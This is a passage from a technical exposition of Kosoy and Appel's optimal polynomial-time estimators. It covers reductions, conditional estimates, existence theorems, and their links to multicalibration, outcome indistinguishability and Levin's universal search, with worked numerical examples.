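In average-case complexity theory, a reduction must preserve answers and must not turn typical questions into rare ones. Kosoy and Appel use a hard-core bit to show that these conditions are too weak for optimal estimators. For example, it is trivial to decide whether a given number, such as 4,000,000, is even. Squaring the number modulo N turns this into the hidden-root problem, with the same answer and the right distribution. The optimal estimate for the hidden-root problem is 1/2, which is a very bad estimate for whether 4,000,000 is even.

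The reduction is harmless in average-case theory, where it only has to show that the first problem is easy if the second is. But an optimal estimator may be uncertain, and here the uncertainty comes from information that the translation hides. Kosoy and Appel therefore require reductions to be pseudo-invertible, which means that an efficient program, given a translated question, must be able to sample the original questions that translate to it with roughly the right probabilities. Squaring modulo N fails this requirement because the program would have to find square roots. Deleting 50 irrelevant random digits meets it because the program can add 50 new ones.

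With this requirement, an optimal estimator for the second problem also gives optimal answers to the first. If another estimator did better on the first problem, we could use it to beat the supposedly optimal estimator on the second. Given a question y from the second problem, we would draw a question from the first that translates to y and give the other estimator's answer to it.

A randomised translation may also preserve the answer only on average, in which case the estimator translates the question many times and averages its answers. With 10,000 translations of a yes-or-no question, averaging adds an error of at most about 0.01. The distribution of translated questions may differ from that of the second problem, but only by weights that an efficient program can compute. Levin's domination condition only limits how large the weights can be.

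Some problems are complete under these reductions, including one for SampNP, the class of NP problems with samplable distributions. Each question in this problem contains a random string that is run as a sampling program, the string x that this program prints within a time limit, and a second random string that begins with a checking program. The answer is yes if some certificate makes the checking program accept x within the limit. To translate a question x from another problem in the class, a program adds that problem's sampler and checker to x and fills the rest with random bits. The translated question contains x, so x is easy to recover.

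If the checker has 100 bits and the sampler 200, a random string begins with these two programs with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰. The resulting factor of 2³⁰⁰ does not depend on k, so the asymptotic theory treats it as a constant. An optimal estimator for the complete problem would thus yield one for every problem in SampNP, under conditions on how the permitted resources and shortfalls grow. But losing a factor of 2³⁰⁰ makes the guarantee useless for questions of any practical size.

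### Conditional probability in two ways

The probability of L given M can be defined in two natural ways. One is to draw only questions for which M is true and look for an optimal estimator on them. The other is to keep all the questions, estimate the probability of "L and M", and divide it by the probability of M. Kosoy and Appel prove that this quotient is an optimal estimator in the first sense. Conversely, multiplying an estimator for L given M by one for M gives an estimator for "L and M". Both proofs use the orthogonality condition.

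For example, let M be "at least one of two hidden roots is odd" and let L be "both are odd". L has probability 1/4 and M has probability 3/4, so the probability of L divided by that of M is 1/3. Among the questions for which M is true, always predicting 1/3 for L gives a Brier score of 0.222, and no efficient predictor does appreciably better.

To see why division works, let R be the estimate for M, J the estimate for "L and M", and C = J/R. Let m and f be the truth values of M and L. Then

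m·(C − f) = (J − m·f) − (R − m)·C

No efficient test correlates with J − m·f. None correlates with (R − m)·C either, because an efficient test of R can compute C and multiply by it. So no efficient test correlates with the error of C where M is true.

Averaging over only the questions where M is true divides the permitted error by the probability of M. If tests can have a correlation of at most 0.0001 on all questions, and M is true for 1% of them, the limit for the conditional estimate is about 0.01. The quotient J/R can also exceed 1 when R is close to zero. If J were 0.02 and R only 0.01, it would be 2, so Kosoy and Appel cap it at 1. They show that this is safe because an efficient test could detect any frequent or large excess of J over R.

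### Uniqueness

Two optimal estimators for the same problem can disagree on any finite set of questions, but they must agree closely on average. If P and Q both satisfy the orthogonality condition, E[(P − Q)²] is a permitted shortfall. The proof uses P − Q as a test of both:

(P − Q)² = (P − f)·(P − Q) − (Q − f)·(P − Q)

The theorem assumes that the questions almost always have polynomial length, so that a test can run both estimators on them. If no test has a correlation above 0.0001, the average squared difference is at most 0.0002. The estimators then differ by more than 0.1 on at most 2% of questions.

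This agreement covers only questions that the distribution can produce. For conditional probabilities, that appears to exclude every question where the condition is false, since an estimator for L given M is judged only where M is true.

### What if a false statement were true?

Kosoy and Appel prove that optimal estimators can give determinate answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, provided the statement is hard enough to refute. In classical logic the question is meaningless, because a false statement implies everything. Suppose that two hidden roots are both even. The premise "at least one is odd" is then false, but an efficient observer cannot tell, and the probability that both are odd given this premise is still about 1/3.

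The theorem says that any two optimal estimators for L given M must agree on average over all questions, including those for which M is false. It requires an estimator R for M that satisfies the orthogonality condition and never falls below some positive bound. With P and Q now standing for the two conditional estimators, an efficient test can compute (P − Q)², so

E[R·(P − Q)²] ≈ E[m·(P − Q)²]

The left-hand side includes every question, while the right-hand side includes only those for which M is true, where the difference is small by the uniqueness theorem. If R is always at least r, the average squared difference over all questions is therefore at most about 1/r times a small quantity.

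In the example, R is always 3/4. If tests have correlations of at most 0.0001, the average squared difference over all questions is at most 0.0004. Even if the whole difference falls on the quarter of questions for which both roots are even, the average squared difference on those questions is at most 0.0016, which corresponds to a typical difference of 0.04.

Sometimes an efficient algorithm can give the right answer whenever the premise is true. Suppose the question gives one root, which is odd, but only the square of the other. Under the premise that one root is odd and the other even, the algorithm answers that the hidden root is even. A conditional estimator must almost always give the same answer, even when both roots are in fact odd.

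If a premise is easy to refute, the guarantee disappears. For example, a polynomial-time algorithm can show that 7,614,829 is not prime. One estimator could answer 0 to every question about what would follow if a composite number were prime, and another could answer 1. Both could be optimal, because only their answers about actual primes count under the definition. In MIRI's informal description, one can condition on a falsehood only while lacking the resources to find out that it is false. If a premise is easy to refute for some questions and hard for others, the comparison above still limits the differences where R is large, but limits them very little where R is close to zero.

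The premise must also be true for a reasonable share of the questions. If R is 0.01 everywhere and tests can have correlations of up to 0.0001, two conditional estimators can have an average squared difference of 0.03, or a typical difference of 0.17. A premise that is never true has no conditional distribution. The theorem therefore does not cover what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5, or if a particular unproved conjecture turned out to be false, because such a statement has the same truth value for every question.

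Even where the theorem applies, the answer depends on how the questions are generated. If someone picks hidden roots that are odd 90% of the time, at least one root is odd in 99% of pairs and both are odd in 81%. The conditional probability that both are odd, given that at least one is, is then 0.81/0.99, or about 82%, instead of 1/3. A pair of squares whose hidden roots are both even could come from either procedure, and an efficient observer who knew only the procedure would assign that pair a different conditional probability in each case.

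Kosoy and Appel mention a proposal to use such conditional values to resolve paradoxes in decision theory, where a reasoner asks what would happen if it made a choice that it will not make. Their theorem shows that efficient estimators agree on an answer under the stated conditions. This answer reflects what is true in similar cases where the premise holds, and the theorem does not show that it is the right one to use in making the choice. A reasoner that can efficiently predict its own choice also gets no determinate answer about the alternatives, because it can refute the premise that it will choose one of them.

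## When optimal estimators exist

Proving that a particular predictor is an optimal estimator means proving that no efficient algorithm does appreciably better, which complexity theorists can rarely do. The proof was easy for a hard-core bit because its definition already rules out better guesses. For most other problems, Kosoy and Appel instead prove that an optimal estimator exists without finding the probabilities it gives.

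### Advice that names the best program

The first of the two existence theorems covers every distributional estimation problem, even one whose true answers no program can compute. It uses the two-parameter version of the theory, where J is the size of the question and k is the computing budget. Predictors may take time polynomial in J and k and use advice of logarithmic length.

For each J and k, the advice is the program with the lowest Brier score on questions of size J among all programs of at most log k bits, each stopped after k steps. The estimator runs this program on the question for k steps and outputs its answer. Kosoy and Appel call this construction rather trivial.

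The advice can be impossible to compute, because finding the best program requires comparing candidate programs' answers with the correct ones. Suppose the question is whether a random J-bit program halts. For a large enough k, the best program contains a table of all the correct answers, so an algorithm that produced the advice would solve the halting problem. If the distribution and the true answers are computable, so is the advice, but computing it may take exponential time or longer.

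Kosoy proved the first theorem of this kind in the post *Optimal predictor schemes*, where the predictors are Boolean circuits of polynomial size. The circuit can differ for each J and k, which amounts to advice of polynomial length. In a follow-up she reduced the advice to logarithmic length.

### Averaging over time budgets

Suppose a competitor takes k² steps. The estimator cannot imitate it with budget k but can with budget k², so the estimator's score at k² is at least as good as the competitor's at k. The competitor's lead at k is therefore at most the estimator's improvement from k to k².

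This improvement can be large for only a few budgets. In the sequence 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each budget is the square of the previous one. If the estimator scores 0.25 at the start and never gets worse, its improvements along the sequence add up to at most 0.25, so no more than two of them can exceed 0.1.

The permitted shortfall fits this argument because it weights each k by 1/(k log k), which gives the range from 16 to 256 about the same total weight as the range from 4.3 billion to 1.8 × 10¹⁹. On the corresponding scale, log₂ log₂ k, squaring k adds one unit, and raising k to the power c adds log₂ c units.

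A competitor's time may depend on J as well as k. Kosoy and Appel show that any polynomial in J and k is at most about (k + 2) to the power log q(J), where q is another polynomial. Such a competitor is at most log log q(J) units ahead of the estimator, so the weighted sum of its leads is at most a fixed multiple of log log q(J), which is exactly what the condition allows.

According to a reply to a reader's question about *Optimal predictor schemes*, no rate of growth of the budget with the size of the question is enough for the shortfall to tend to zero, and only an average over budgets converges. The reply adds that a different version might need a less extreme range of budgets, but only with further assumptions about the model of computation.

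### Problems that count as certain

The averaging also affects which problems can have intermediate probabilities. An algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time if it takes at most 2^((log n)^m) steps for some fixed m. For n = 1,000 and m = 2, that is about 10³⁰ steps. The table compares such limits by their log log, which is the number of times one must square 2 to reach them.

| J | Squarings to reach J | To reach J³ | To reach 2^((log J)³) | To reach 2^J |
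|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ | 4 | 5.6 | 12 | 16 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 6 | 7.6 | 18 | 64 |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 8 | 9.6 | 24 | 256 |

The condition allows the weighted sum of shortfalls to grow in proportion to log log J. The log log of the quasi-polynomial limit in the fourth column is always three times log log J, so a predictor can be useless at every budget below this limit and still meet the condition. The log log of the exponential limit in the last column outgrows every fixed multiple of log log J, so a predictor that is useless up to that limit fails the condition.

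Suppose an algorithm solves a problem in quasi-polynomial time. A competitor can run it for k steps and answer 0 if it has not finished. The competitor's error is then a permitted shortfall, so an optimal estimator's error must be one too. Kosoy and Appel conclude that every such problem counts as completely certain.

For example, László Babai found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for deciding whether two networks are identical except for the names of their points. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for all networks, yet in this version of the theory an optimal estimator must be almost certain of the answer. The parity of a hidden square root can still have probability 1/2 over a wide range of budgets, because known factoring methods take more than quasi-polynomial time.

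### Learning from sampled examples

The second existence theorem replaces the uncomputable advice with a search. It applies to samplable problems, for which an efficient program can generate questions along with unbiased estimates of their answers. Kosoy and Appel compare this class very roughly to problems whose yes and no answers both have short certificates, since the sampler's random bits can serve as evidence for either answer.

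Let l be log₂(k + 2), rounded down. For a yes-or-no question, the estimator works as follows:

1. It draws 2l² example questions from the sampler, with an estimated answer for each.
2. It runs every program of at most l bits on every example, for k steps each time.
3. It keeps the program whose answers have the smallest average squared difference from the estimated answers.
4. It runs this program on the actual question for k steps and outputs the result.

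For a budget of k = 1,000,000, l is 19. There are 1,048,575 programs of up to 19 bits and 722 examples, so the search takes up to

1,048,575 × 722 × 1,000,000 ≈ 7.6 × 10¹⁴ steps

A computer that performs a billion steps per second would need almost nine days to produce one probability, not counting the time to draw the examples. The algorithm is still efficient by the theory's definition, because the search takes at most about 4k²(log k)² steps, which is polynomial in k. An earlier version of Kosoy's algorithm was even slower because it used J·k examples, which for J = 100 would be a hundred million instead of 722.

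The estimated answers may be very noisy. Suppose the true answer to a question is 0.3, and the sampler outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. A program that answers 0.3 has an average squared difference of 0.21 from the sampler's outputs, while a program that answers 0.5 has an average of 0.25. The gap of 0.04 is the squared error of the second answer. In general, the noise adds the same amount to every program's score, so it does not change which program is best.

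The estimator needs no advice beyond what the sampler uses. If the sampler is uniform, so is the estimator, yet it is optimal even relative to predictors that have logarithmic advice. This is possible because, once the budget is large enough, the search includes programs with advice of that length built in. For hidden roots, the theorem therefore gives a uniform optimal estimator.

### How much the examples guarantee

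The search is a case of agnostic learning, in which a learner picks a rule from a given class and has to do nearly as well as the best rule in it, even if none of them is accurate. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the rule with the smallest error on the examples. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so a few hundred examples can give some information about the accuracy of a million programs.

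They are not very informative at this size. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, there is at least a 99% chance that all the programs' measured scores are within about 0.115 of their true scores. The chosen program could thus be 0.23 worse than the best one, and a predictor that always answers 1/2 has a Brier score of only 0.25. Reducing the possible loss to 0.02 in this way would take programs of about 1,740 bits, and hence a budget of more than 10⁵⁰⁰. The loss allowed in Kosoy and Appel's proof shrinks as 1/√(log k), which is extremely slow but fast enough to keep the weighted sum bounded.

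The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose the examples are hidden roots too hard for any 19-bit program, and that the million programs guess independently. The best will be right on about 59% of the 722 examples by chance. If it answers 0.59 and 0.41 instead of 1 and 0, its measured score is 0.242, so the algorithm selects it over the constant 1/2. On new questions its score is 0.258, only 0.008 worse than the constant.

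The limit on program length is a more serious obstacle in practice. 19 bits is less than three letters of ordinary text, and a program of 1,000 bits is not considered until the budget reaches about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹. This delay does not affect the theorem, because the theorem is asymptotic.

### One answer for each size

Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose that the answer to every question of size n depends only on n, and let P be an optimal estimator without advice. One of its competitors always answers 0 and another always answers 1. For each n, one of the two has a Brier score of exactly 0. If P's permitted shortfalls against them are ε₀ and ε₁, its own score is at most

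ε₀(n) + ε₁(n)

This sum is also a permitted shortfall, so P must be nearly perfect. If no efficient algorithm without advice is nearly perfect on the problem, then no optimal estimator without advice exists, even though one bit of advice would make the problem trivial.

Kosoy and Appel extend the argument to estimators with a time budget. Because such an estimator may fail at any particular budget, they pick a budget k at random below a quasi-polynomial limit, with probability proportional to 1/(k log k), and round the estimator's answer to 0 or 1. If the limit is high enough, the budgets at which the estimator fails are unlikely to be picked, and the procedure gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3. So if a question about J has no randomised quasi-polynomial algorithm of this accuracy, it has no optimal estimator without advice.

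The class of NP problems with samplable distributions has a complete problem under Kosoy and Appel's reductions. By the first existence theorem, this problem has an optimal estimator with logarithmic advice. It probably has no optimal estimator without advice, because such an estimator would give randomised quasi-polynomial algorithms for all NP questions whose answers depend only on the size of the input.

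Kosoy and Appel leave open whether optimal estimators exist with a constant number of advice bits. In a world like Impagliazzo's Heuristica, where NP problems are easy on average, a nearly perfect estimator would exist for these problems and would be optimal. If NP is hard on average, an optimal estimator may or may not exist, and they suggest that whether one exists could divide Impagliazzo's worlds further.

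### The clash with the Benford sentences

The Benford sentences have this form. There is one question for each n, but the Benford test requires a probability that approaches 0.301. If n is the size parameter, the constant 0.301 has a Brier score of 0.489 when the answer is yes and 0.091 when it is no. At every n, either "always 0" or "always 1" scores 0, so one of them beats the constant by at least 0.091.

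With one bit of advice for each n, an optimal estimator must determine the first digit with near certainty. Without advice, no optimal estimator exists unless some efficient algorithm can find nearly all the digits. The theory does not give 0.301 in either case. The two frameworks give different results because Garrabrant and colleagues compare a predictor's answers with frequencies along the sequence, while Kosoy and Appel compare scores separately at each size, where there is only one correct answer.

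Drawing n at random could remove the conflict. Let k now be the size parameter, and let the question be about a random n with k binary digits. The assumption needed is of the same kind as for a random digit of π: for every efficient test S with the permitted advice, the quantity

|Pr[S accepts n and 3↑ⁿ3 begins with 1] − log₁₀2 · Pr[S accepts n]|

is negligible in k. The constant log₁₀2 then satisfies the orthogonality condition, so it is an optimal estimator. This is an inference from the theorems, which Kosoy and Appel do not apply to the Benford sentences.

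Part of the idea comes from Kosoy's post *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test* (2015), which calls a distributional problem irreducible with expectation α if no efficient yes-or-no test correlates appreciably with the difference between the true answers and α. The post proves that optimal predictors for such a problem are close to a constant on average, and formally relates these problems to Garrabrant's irreducible patterns.

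One direction of such a relation is easy to see for random k-bit n. Suppose that the Benford sentences are an irreducible pattern with probability log₁₀2, as Garrabrant and colleagues conjecture. For fixed k, writing a test's advice and its most favourable coin tosses into its code gives a selection rule whose length is polynomial in k. This rule is fast enough for large k because rules are allowed at least as many steps as the sentence's position in the list, which grows exponentially with k.

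The definition of an irreducible pattern then limits how far the frequency of true sentences among those selected can be from 0.301. If k is 100 and the rule's length times the constant in the definition is 10,000, the quantity above is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. In general it shrinks roughly as 2^(−k/2), so it is negligible. The conjecture behind the generalised Benford test therefore implies that 0.301 is an optimal estimator for random n.

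The repaired version requires less of a predictor than the Benford test does. For every k, an optimal estimator could answer 0 for the first thousand k-bit values of n, because these are a negligible share of all k-bit numbers. It would then answer 0 infinitely often and fail the Benford test. The repaired version also allows predictors less time, only polynomial in the number of digits of n.

### Variants and later work

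*Optimal predictors for global probability measures* (2015), one of several variants Kosoy tried while developing the framework, uses one fixed distribution over all questions instead of a separate one for each question size. Only the computing budget grows, so the error condition has one parameter instead of two. Analogous existence theorems hold in this setting.

*Bounded Solomonoff induction using optimal predictor schemes* applies the sampling algorithm to predicting the next bit of a sequence. The post constructs a single problem that covers a class of sequence-generating programs and proves that an optimal predictor for this problem is also optimal for each program in the class. In these programs, later bits may depend directly on the coin tosses used to generate earlier bits, even though the predictor sees only the bits.

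Other work concerns questions whose answers depend on the predictors themselves. Kosoy and Appel report that systems of optimal estimators exist for such questions, though they leave the results out of their paper. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem and requires the advice to be random. They suggest using these systems to model games between rational agents with limited computing time. In *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems*, each player has a model of the others and uses an optimal predictor to estimate the expected utility of its possible actions. (CDT is causal decision theory, which judges an action by its causal effects.)

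Kosoy's next major paper, *Forecasting using incomplete models*, instead applies the methods of logical induction to ordinary sequence prediction, according to MIRI's June 2018 announcement. Its forecaster uses models that describe only part of an environment, so it can make predictions about environments even when they are as complex as the forecaster or more complex.

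## Predictors that no efficient test can fault

The orthogonality condition requires that no efficient test correlate with a predictor's errors. Machine learning researchers reached nearly the same condition while studying fairness. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) discusses a lender who estimates the probability that each applicant will repay a loan. Suppose that 35% of the people in a disadvantaged community would repay, and the lender assigns every member of the community a probability of 35%. These predictions are well calibrated. But if the lender's data are enough to identify a quarter of the community of whom 80% would repay, the predictions are unfair to the people in that quarter.

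A predictor can't be expected to be accurate on every possible group, because one group consists of exactly the people who will repay. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require accuracy only on groups that some algorithm from a given class can pick out from the data. The class can be as large as all polynomial-size circuits, where a circuit is a fixed network of logic gates for inputs of one length.

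### Accuracy on every group

Let f(x) be the true answer to question x and P(x) the prediction. A test S outputs 1 if x belongs to a certain group and 0 otherwise. The predictor is multiaccurate for a collection of tests if, for every S in it,

|E[S(x)·(P(x) − f(x))]| ≤ ε

Under this condition, errors within a group can cancel. If P gave 20% to half of a group and 80% to the other half, while half of the people in each would repay, the group's average would still be right. Multicalibration excludes this by applying the condition separately to the questions that receive each answer v:

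|E[S(x)·(P(x) − f(x)) | P(x) = v]| ≤ ε

It makes an exception for answers that P gives very rarely.

In the orthogonality condition, a test T receives both x and P(x), and |E[(P − f)·T]| must be small. Any group S and answer v give such a test. Let T output S(x) if the prediction is v, and 0 otherwise. Then

E[(P − f)·T] = Pr[P = v] · E[S·(P − f) | P = v]

If the left-hand side is at most 0.001 and P gives the answer v on a tenth of the questions, the conditional error is at most 0.01. So the orthogonality condition implies multicalibration for all efficient tests, except at answers that P rarely gives.

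For the converse, suppose that P gives only a limited number of different answers, for instance because it rounds them to two decimal places. For each answer v, T(x, v) is a test of x alone, and

E[(P − f)·T] = Σ Pr[P = v] · E[(P − f)·T(x, v) | P = v], summed over the answers v

Multicalibration makes the conditional average on the right-hand side small for every common answer v, and rare answers contribute little to the sum. Tests here may output any number between 0 and 1. A test with negative outputs is the difference of two such tests, which at most doubles the error. Up to these changes in the permitted error, the orthogonality condition is equivalent to multicalibration against all efficient tests. This equivalence comes from comparing the definitions, since Kosoy and Appel do not mention multicalibration in their discussion of related work.

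### Telling predicted outcomes from real ones

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes the same idea in the language of cryptography. For example, a medical board might check a program that predicts each patient's probability of surviving for five years. The board receives a patient's file with an outcome attached. The outcome is either what really happened or the result of tossing a coin that lands on "survives" with the predicted probability. The program passes if the board cannot tell which it has received.

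For a test A that receives x and an outcome, the difference between its probabilities of outputting 1 in the two cases is

|E[(f(x) − P(x))·(A(x, 1) − A(x, 0))]|

The second factor is a test with values between −1 and 1. A predictor's simulated outcomes therefore pass every test exactly when the predictor's errors don't correlate with any test of this form.

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access:

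- The board receives only files and outcomes.
- It also receives the prediction for each patient in the sample.
- It can ask the program for predictions about any patient, including invented ones.
- It can read the program's code.

The first level is provably equivalent to multiaccuracy and the second to multicalibration, for closely related collections of tests. The levels differ when the tests are weaker than the predictor. But if the tests include all efficient algorithms and the predictor is efficient and deterministic, all four levels coincide, because a test can contain the predictor's program and run it.

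One of Dwork and colleagues' examples matches Kosoy and Appel's result on hard-core bits. Suppose half of all outcomes are certain to be 1 and half are certain to be 0, but no efficient observer can tell which are which. A model that gives every outcome a probability of 1/2 of being 1 then passes every efficient test. Dwork and colleagues point out that such a model can be wrong about every individual case without any efficient inspection revealing it.

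### Correcting one error at a time

A simple procedure finds a multiaccurate predictor for any f, however complex. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved a general result of this kind in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* in 2009, before the work on fairness. The procedure starts with the constant predictor P = 1/2 and looks for a test S whose correlation with the error P − f exceeds ε, using −S if the correlation is below −ε. It then replaces P with P − εS and repeats the search. Each correction changes the Brier score by ε²·E[S²] − 2ε·E[(P − f)·S]. The first term is at most ε² and the amount subtracted is more than 2ε², so the score falls by more than ε². Kosoy and Appel use the same kind of correction to prove that optimal estimators satisfy the orthogonality condition.

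The score cannot fall below 0, so the number of corrections is at most on the order of 1/ε², which is 100 for ε = 0.1. If the predictor starts at 1/2, its initial score is at most 1/4, so 25 corrections are enough.

For example, let the questions be whether each number from 1 to 12 is prime, let the tests be "odd" and "even", and let ε be 0.1. The initial error has a correlation of 0.167 with "even" and −0.083 with "odd". Only the correlation with "even" exceeds the limit, so the procedure lowers the answers for even numbers by 0.1 at a time.

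| Corrections | Answer if odd | Answer if even | Correlation with "even" | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.117 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.203 |

After two corrections, the predictor is multiaccurate to within 0.1. It is not yet multicalibrated to within 0.1, because two thirds of the numbers that receive the answer 0.5 are prime. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm searches for such errors and corrects the answers on the subsets where it finds them. Here it could change the answers to 2/3 and 1/6, the true conditional probabilities, which would lower the Brier score to 0.181.

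With real data, the algorithm must estimate the errors from examples. Each correction changes which questions receive which answers, so the next subset it checks depends on the examples it has already used. If it reuses those examples carelessly, it could adjust its answers to fit chance patterns in them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this with methods from differential privacy, which limit how much the result can depend on any one example.

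For a million groups, each containing at least a tenth of the population, and a permitted error of 0.1, their bound is on the order of 10⁸ examples, ignoring constants. As the number of groups increases, the number of examples grows only logarithmically, but the running time grows linearly. They show that a faster search is possible exactly when an efficient algorithm can solve a weak form of agnostic learning for the same groups.

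A predictor can be multicalibrated with little loss of accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any given set of predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has an average squared error less than 6α above that of the best predictor in the set, where α is the permitted calibration error. This result resembles the theorem that the orthogonality condition implies optimality.

### How strong the tests may be

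The corrected predictor is more complex than the tests it has to pass, because it contains every test used to correct it. If each test is a circuit of s gates, Dwork and colleagues bound the predictor's size at about s/ε² gates for the first two levels of access. For s = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 gates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound is about s/(α⁴γ), where γ is the smallest group's share of the population, which comes to 100,000 times s when α = γ = 0.1. Their bound is larger because they require accuracy within small subsets, and correcting a small subset lowers the overall score very little.

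An optimal estimator has to pass tests of any polynomial running time, including tests much slower than itself. The correction procedure gives a polynomial-size predictor for each polynomial limit on the tests, but it doesn't give one predictor for all such limits. For tests of n² gates and ε = 1/n, it gives a predictor of about n⁴ gates, but a test of n⁵ gates might still find an error. Repeating the procedure for tests of that size gives a predictor of about n⁷ gates, but even larger tests might find an error in that one.

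A second difficulty is that the predictor may no longer have polynomial size if the error ε is negligible. When ε is 2⁻ⁿ, for example, the bound on the number of corrections is about 4ⁿ. Kosoy and Appel's general existence theorem with advice avoids both difficulties by allowing the estimator to fall short at some time budgets.

Even weak tests can force a predictor to do hard computations if they can query it. Dwork and colleagues show this with a sequence of increasingly hard functions f₁, f₂, …, fₘ, each easy to compute given the one before. The questions are divided into m parts, and the correct answers in part j are the values of fⱼ. One test checks the predictor's answers in the first part directly. For each later part, a test queries the predictor for values of the previous function and uses them to check its answers. Each test is fast, but a predictor that passes them all must compute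 fₘ on almost every question in the last part.

Using such a sequence, they show that some problems have no polynomial-time predictor that passes all the tests in a certain efficient collection. The result assumes that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem that is solvable with polynomial memory. Under the same assumption, these problems also have no optimal estimator that runs in polynomial time without advice and satisfies the orthogonality condition up to a negligible error against tests with logarithmic advice. Such an estimator would pass every test in the collection, because the tests could run it.

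### What multicalibration adds to complexity theory

*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) uses multicalibration to strengthen several older theorems, including Impagliazzo's hard-core lemma. If every efficient program errs on at least 10% of questions, the lemma gives a set of questions on which efficient programs can hardly do better than toss a coin. Holenstein later showed that this set can contain 20% of all questions. It can't be larger in general, because tossing a coin on 20% of the questions already produces errors on 10% of all questions.

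The new version does not assume that the problem is hard. It divides the questions into about 1/ε pieces, and on each piece that is not too small, the tests can hardly distinguish the answers from tosses of a coin with a fixed bias. Suppose that 30% of the answers in such a piece are yes. The questions answered yes and an equal number of randomly chosen questions answered no make up 60% of the piece. The tests can hardly distinguish these two kinds of question, so this 60% is a hard-core set.

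The original lemma follows if every efficient program errs on at least 10% of questions. In that case, the less common answer within each piece must account for at least 10% of questions, on average over the pieces. Otherwise, a program could find the piece that contains each question, give that piece's more common answer, and err on fewer than 10% of them.

Another of these theorems is the dense model theorem. Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches 100-bit seeds to 200 bits. Its outputs from seeds that begin with 0 are a tiny fraction of all 200-bit strings, but the theorem gives a set of about half of all 200-bit strings whose members the tests cannot distinguish from these outputs. Ben Green and Terence Tao used a theorem of this kind to prove that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29.

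The original proof of the dense model theorem repeatedly splits a set into pieces. Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues (2008), in *Dense Subsets of Pseudorandom Sets*, gave a different proof with polynomial instead of exponential complexity. They also applied repeated splitting to hard-core sets, producing partitions whose complexity grew exponentially with 1/ε, because each round of splitting can double the number of pieces. Multicalibration algorithms merge pieces as well as split them, which keeps the complexity polynomial.

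The third result concerns how unpredictable an answer looks to efficient observers. By the earlier theorem, if no efficient program can guess a bit with more than 90% success, the bit looks as if it had at least log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15, bits of average min-entropy. This measure is based on the chance of guessing correctly. The new version gives a value for each piece. In a piece where 30% of the answers are yes, the value is log₂(1/0.7), or about 0.51 bits.

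This version covers only very short answers, because the resources it requires grow doubly exponentially with their length. For questions of 65,536 bits, the earlier theorem allows answers of about 16 bits and the new one only about 4, ignoring constants. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) shows that multiaccuracy with a restricted form of calibration is enough for general theorems of this type, without full multicalibration.

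### Predictors that pass larger tests

*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) proves that a predictor can pass tests polynomially larger than itself if the permitted advantage ε is a constant. The theorem covers every function f, including those whose answers are random.

An argument with Brier scores shows why this is possible. Take 26 circuit sizes, each the square of the one before, and consider the best predictor of each size. The best score falls by at most 1/4 in total, so at one of the 25 steps it falls by at most 0.01. Suppose that a test slightly smaller than the larger size at this step had an advantage above 0.1 against the best predictor of the smaller size. Correcting the predictor with this test would lower its score by more than 0.01, and the corrected predictor would still fit within the larger size. This contradicts the 0.01 limit, so the predictor passes all such tests.

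The step at which this happens depends on f. Dwork and Tankala likewise let the size limit on the tests vary with the function, but keep it below a bound that is the same for all functions. This avoids the known lower bounds on predictor size, which apply when the size of the tests is fixed in advance.

If the first circuit in this argument has n gates, the last has n^(2²⁵) gates, where the exponent is about 33 million. This is still polynomial in n because ε is fixed at 0.1. If ε were 1/n, the number of steps would grow with n, and the sizes would no longer be polynomial.

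The argument with circuit sizes resembles Kosoy and Appel's averaging over time budgets. Both use the fact that a Brier score can improve substantially only a limited number of times. The circuit argument uses one size at which the predictor is good enough. Kosoy and Appel's estimator has to work with every budget, so they allow it to fall short at some of them, and in return it competes with algorithms of every polynomial running time.

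## Universal search and optimal proof systems

Kosoy and Appel's sampling estimator competes with all efficient programs by running every short program and comparing their scores on examples. Levin used a similar idea in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check. In these problems, a computer can evaluate a function g quickly, and the task is to find, for a given x, some y with g(y) = x. For example, g could multiply two whole numbers greater than 1, and x could be 7,614,829. Finding the factors may take a long time, but checking that 271 × 28,099 = 7,614,829 takes one multiplication.

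Universal search works in phases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − l(p)) steps, where l(p) is the program's length in bits.
2. Whenever a program outputs some y, it computes g(y), and this check counts towards the program's steps.
3. If g(y) = x, it outputs y and stops. If no program succeeds, it moves on to the next phase.

The programs are written in a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so the numbers 2^(−l(p)) add up to at most 1. Phase i therefore takes at most 2ⁱ steps, ignoring the cost of switching between programs. Suppose that a program of l bits needs t steps to find a correct answer and check it. It succeeds at the latest in the first phase with 2^(i − l) ≥ t, for which 2ⁱ is less than 2 · 2ˡ · t. All the phases up to that point together take fewer than twice as many steps, so the total is less than

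4 · 2ˡ · t

Running the programs side by side, with each l-bit program getting a fixed share 2^(−l) of the time, removes the factor of 4. If the best program has 20 bits and takes a million steps, the search in phases takes at most 4.2 × 10¹² steps, or a little over an hour at a billion steps per second. If the best program has 300 bits, the factor 2³⁰⁰ alone is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

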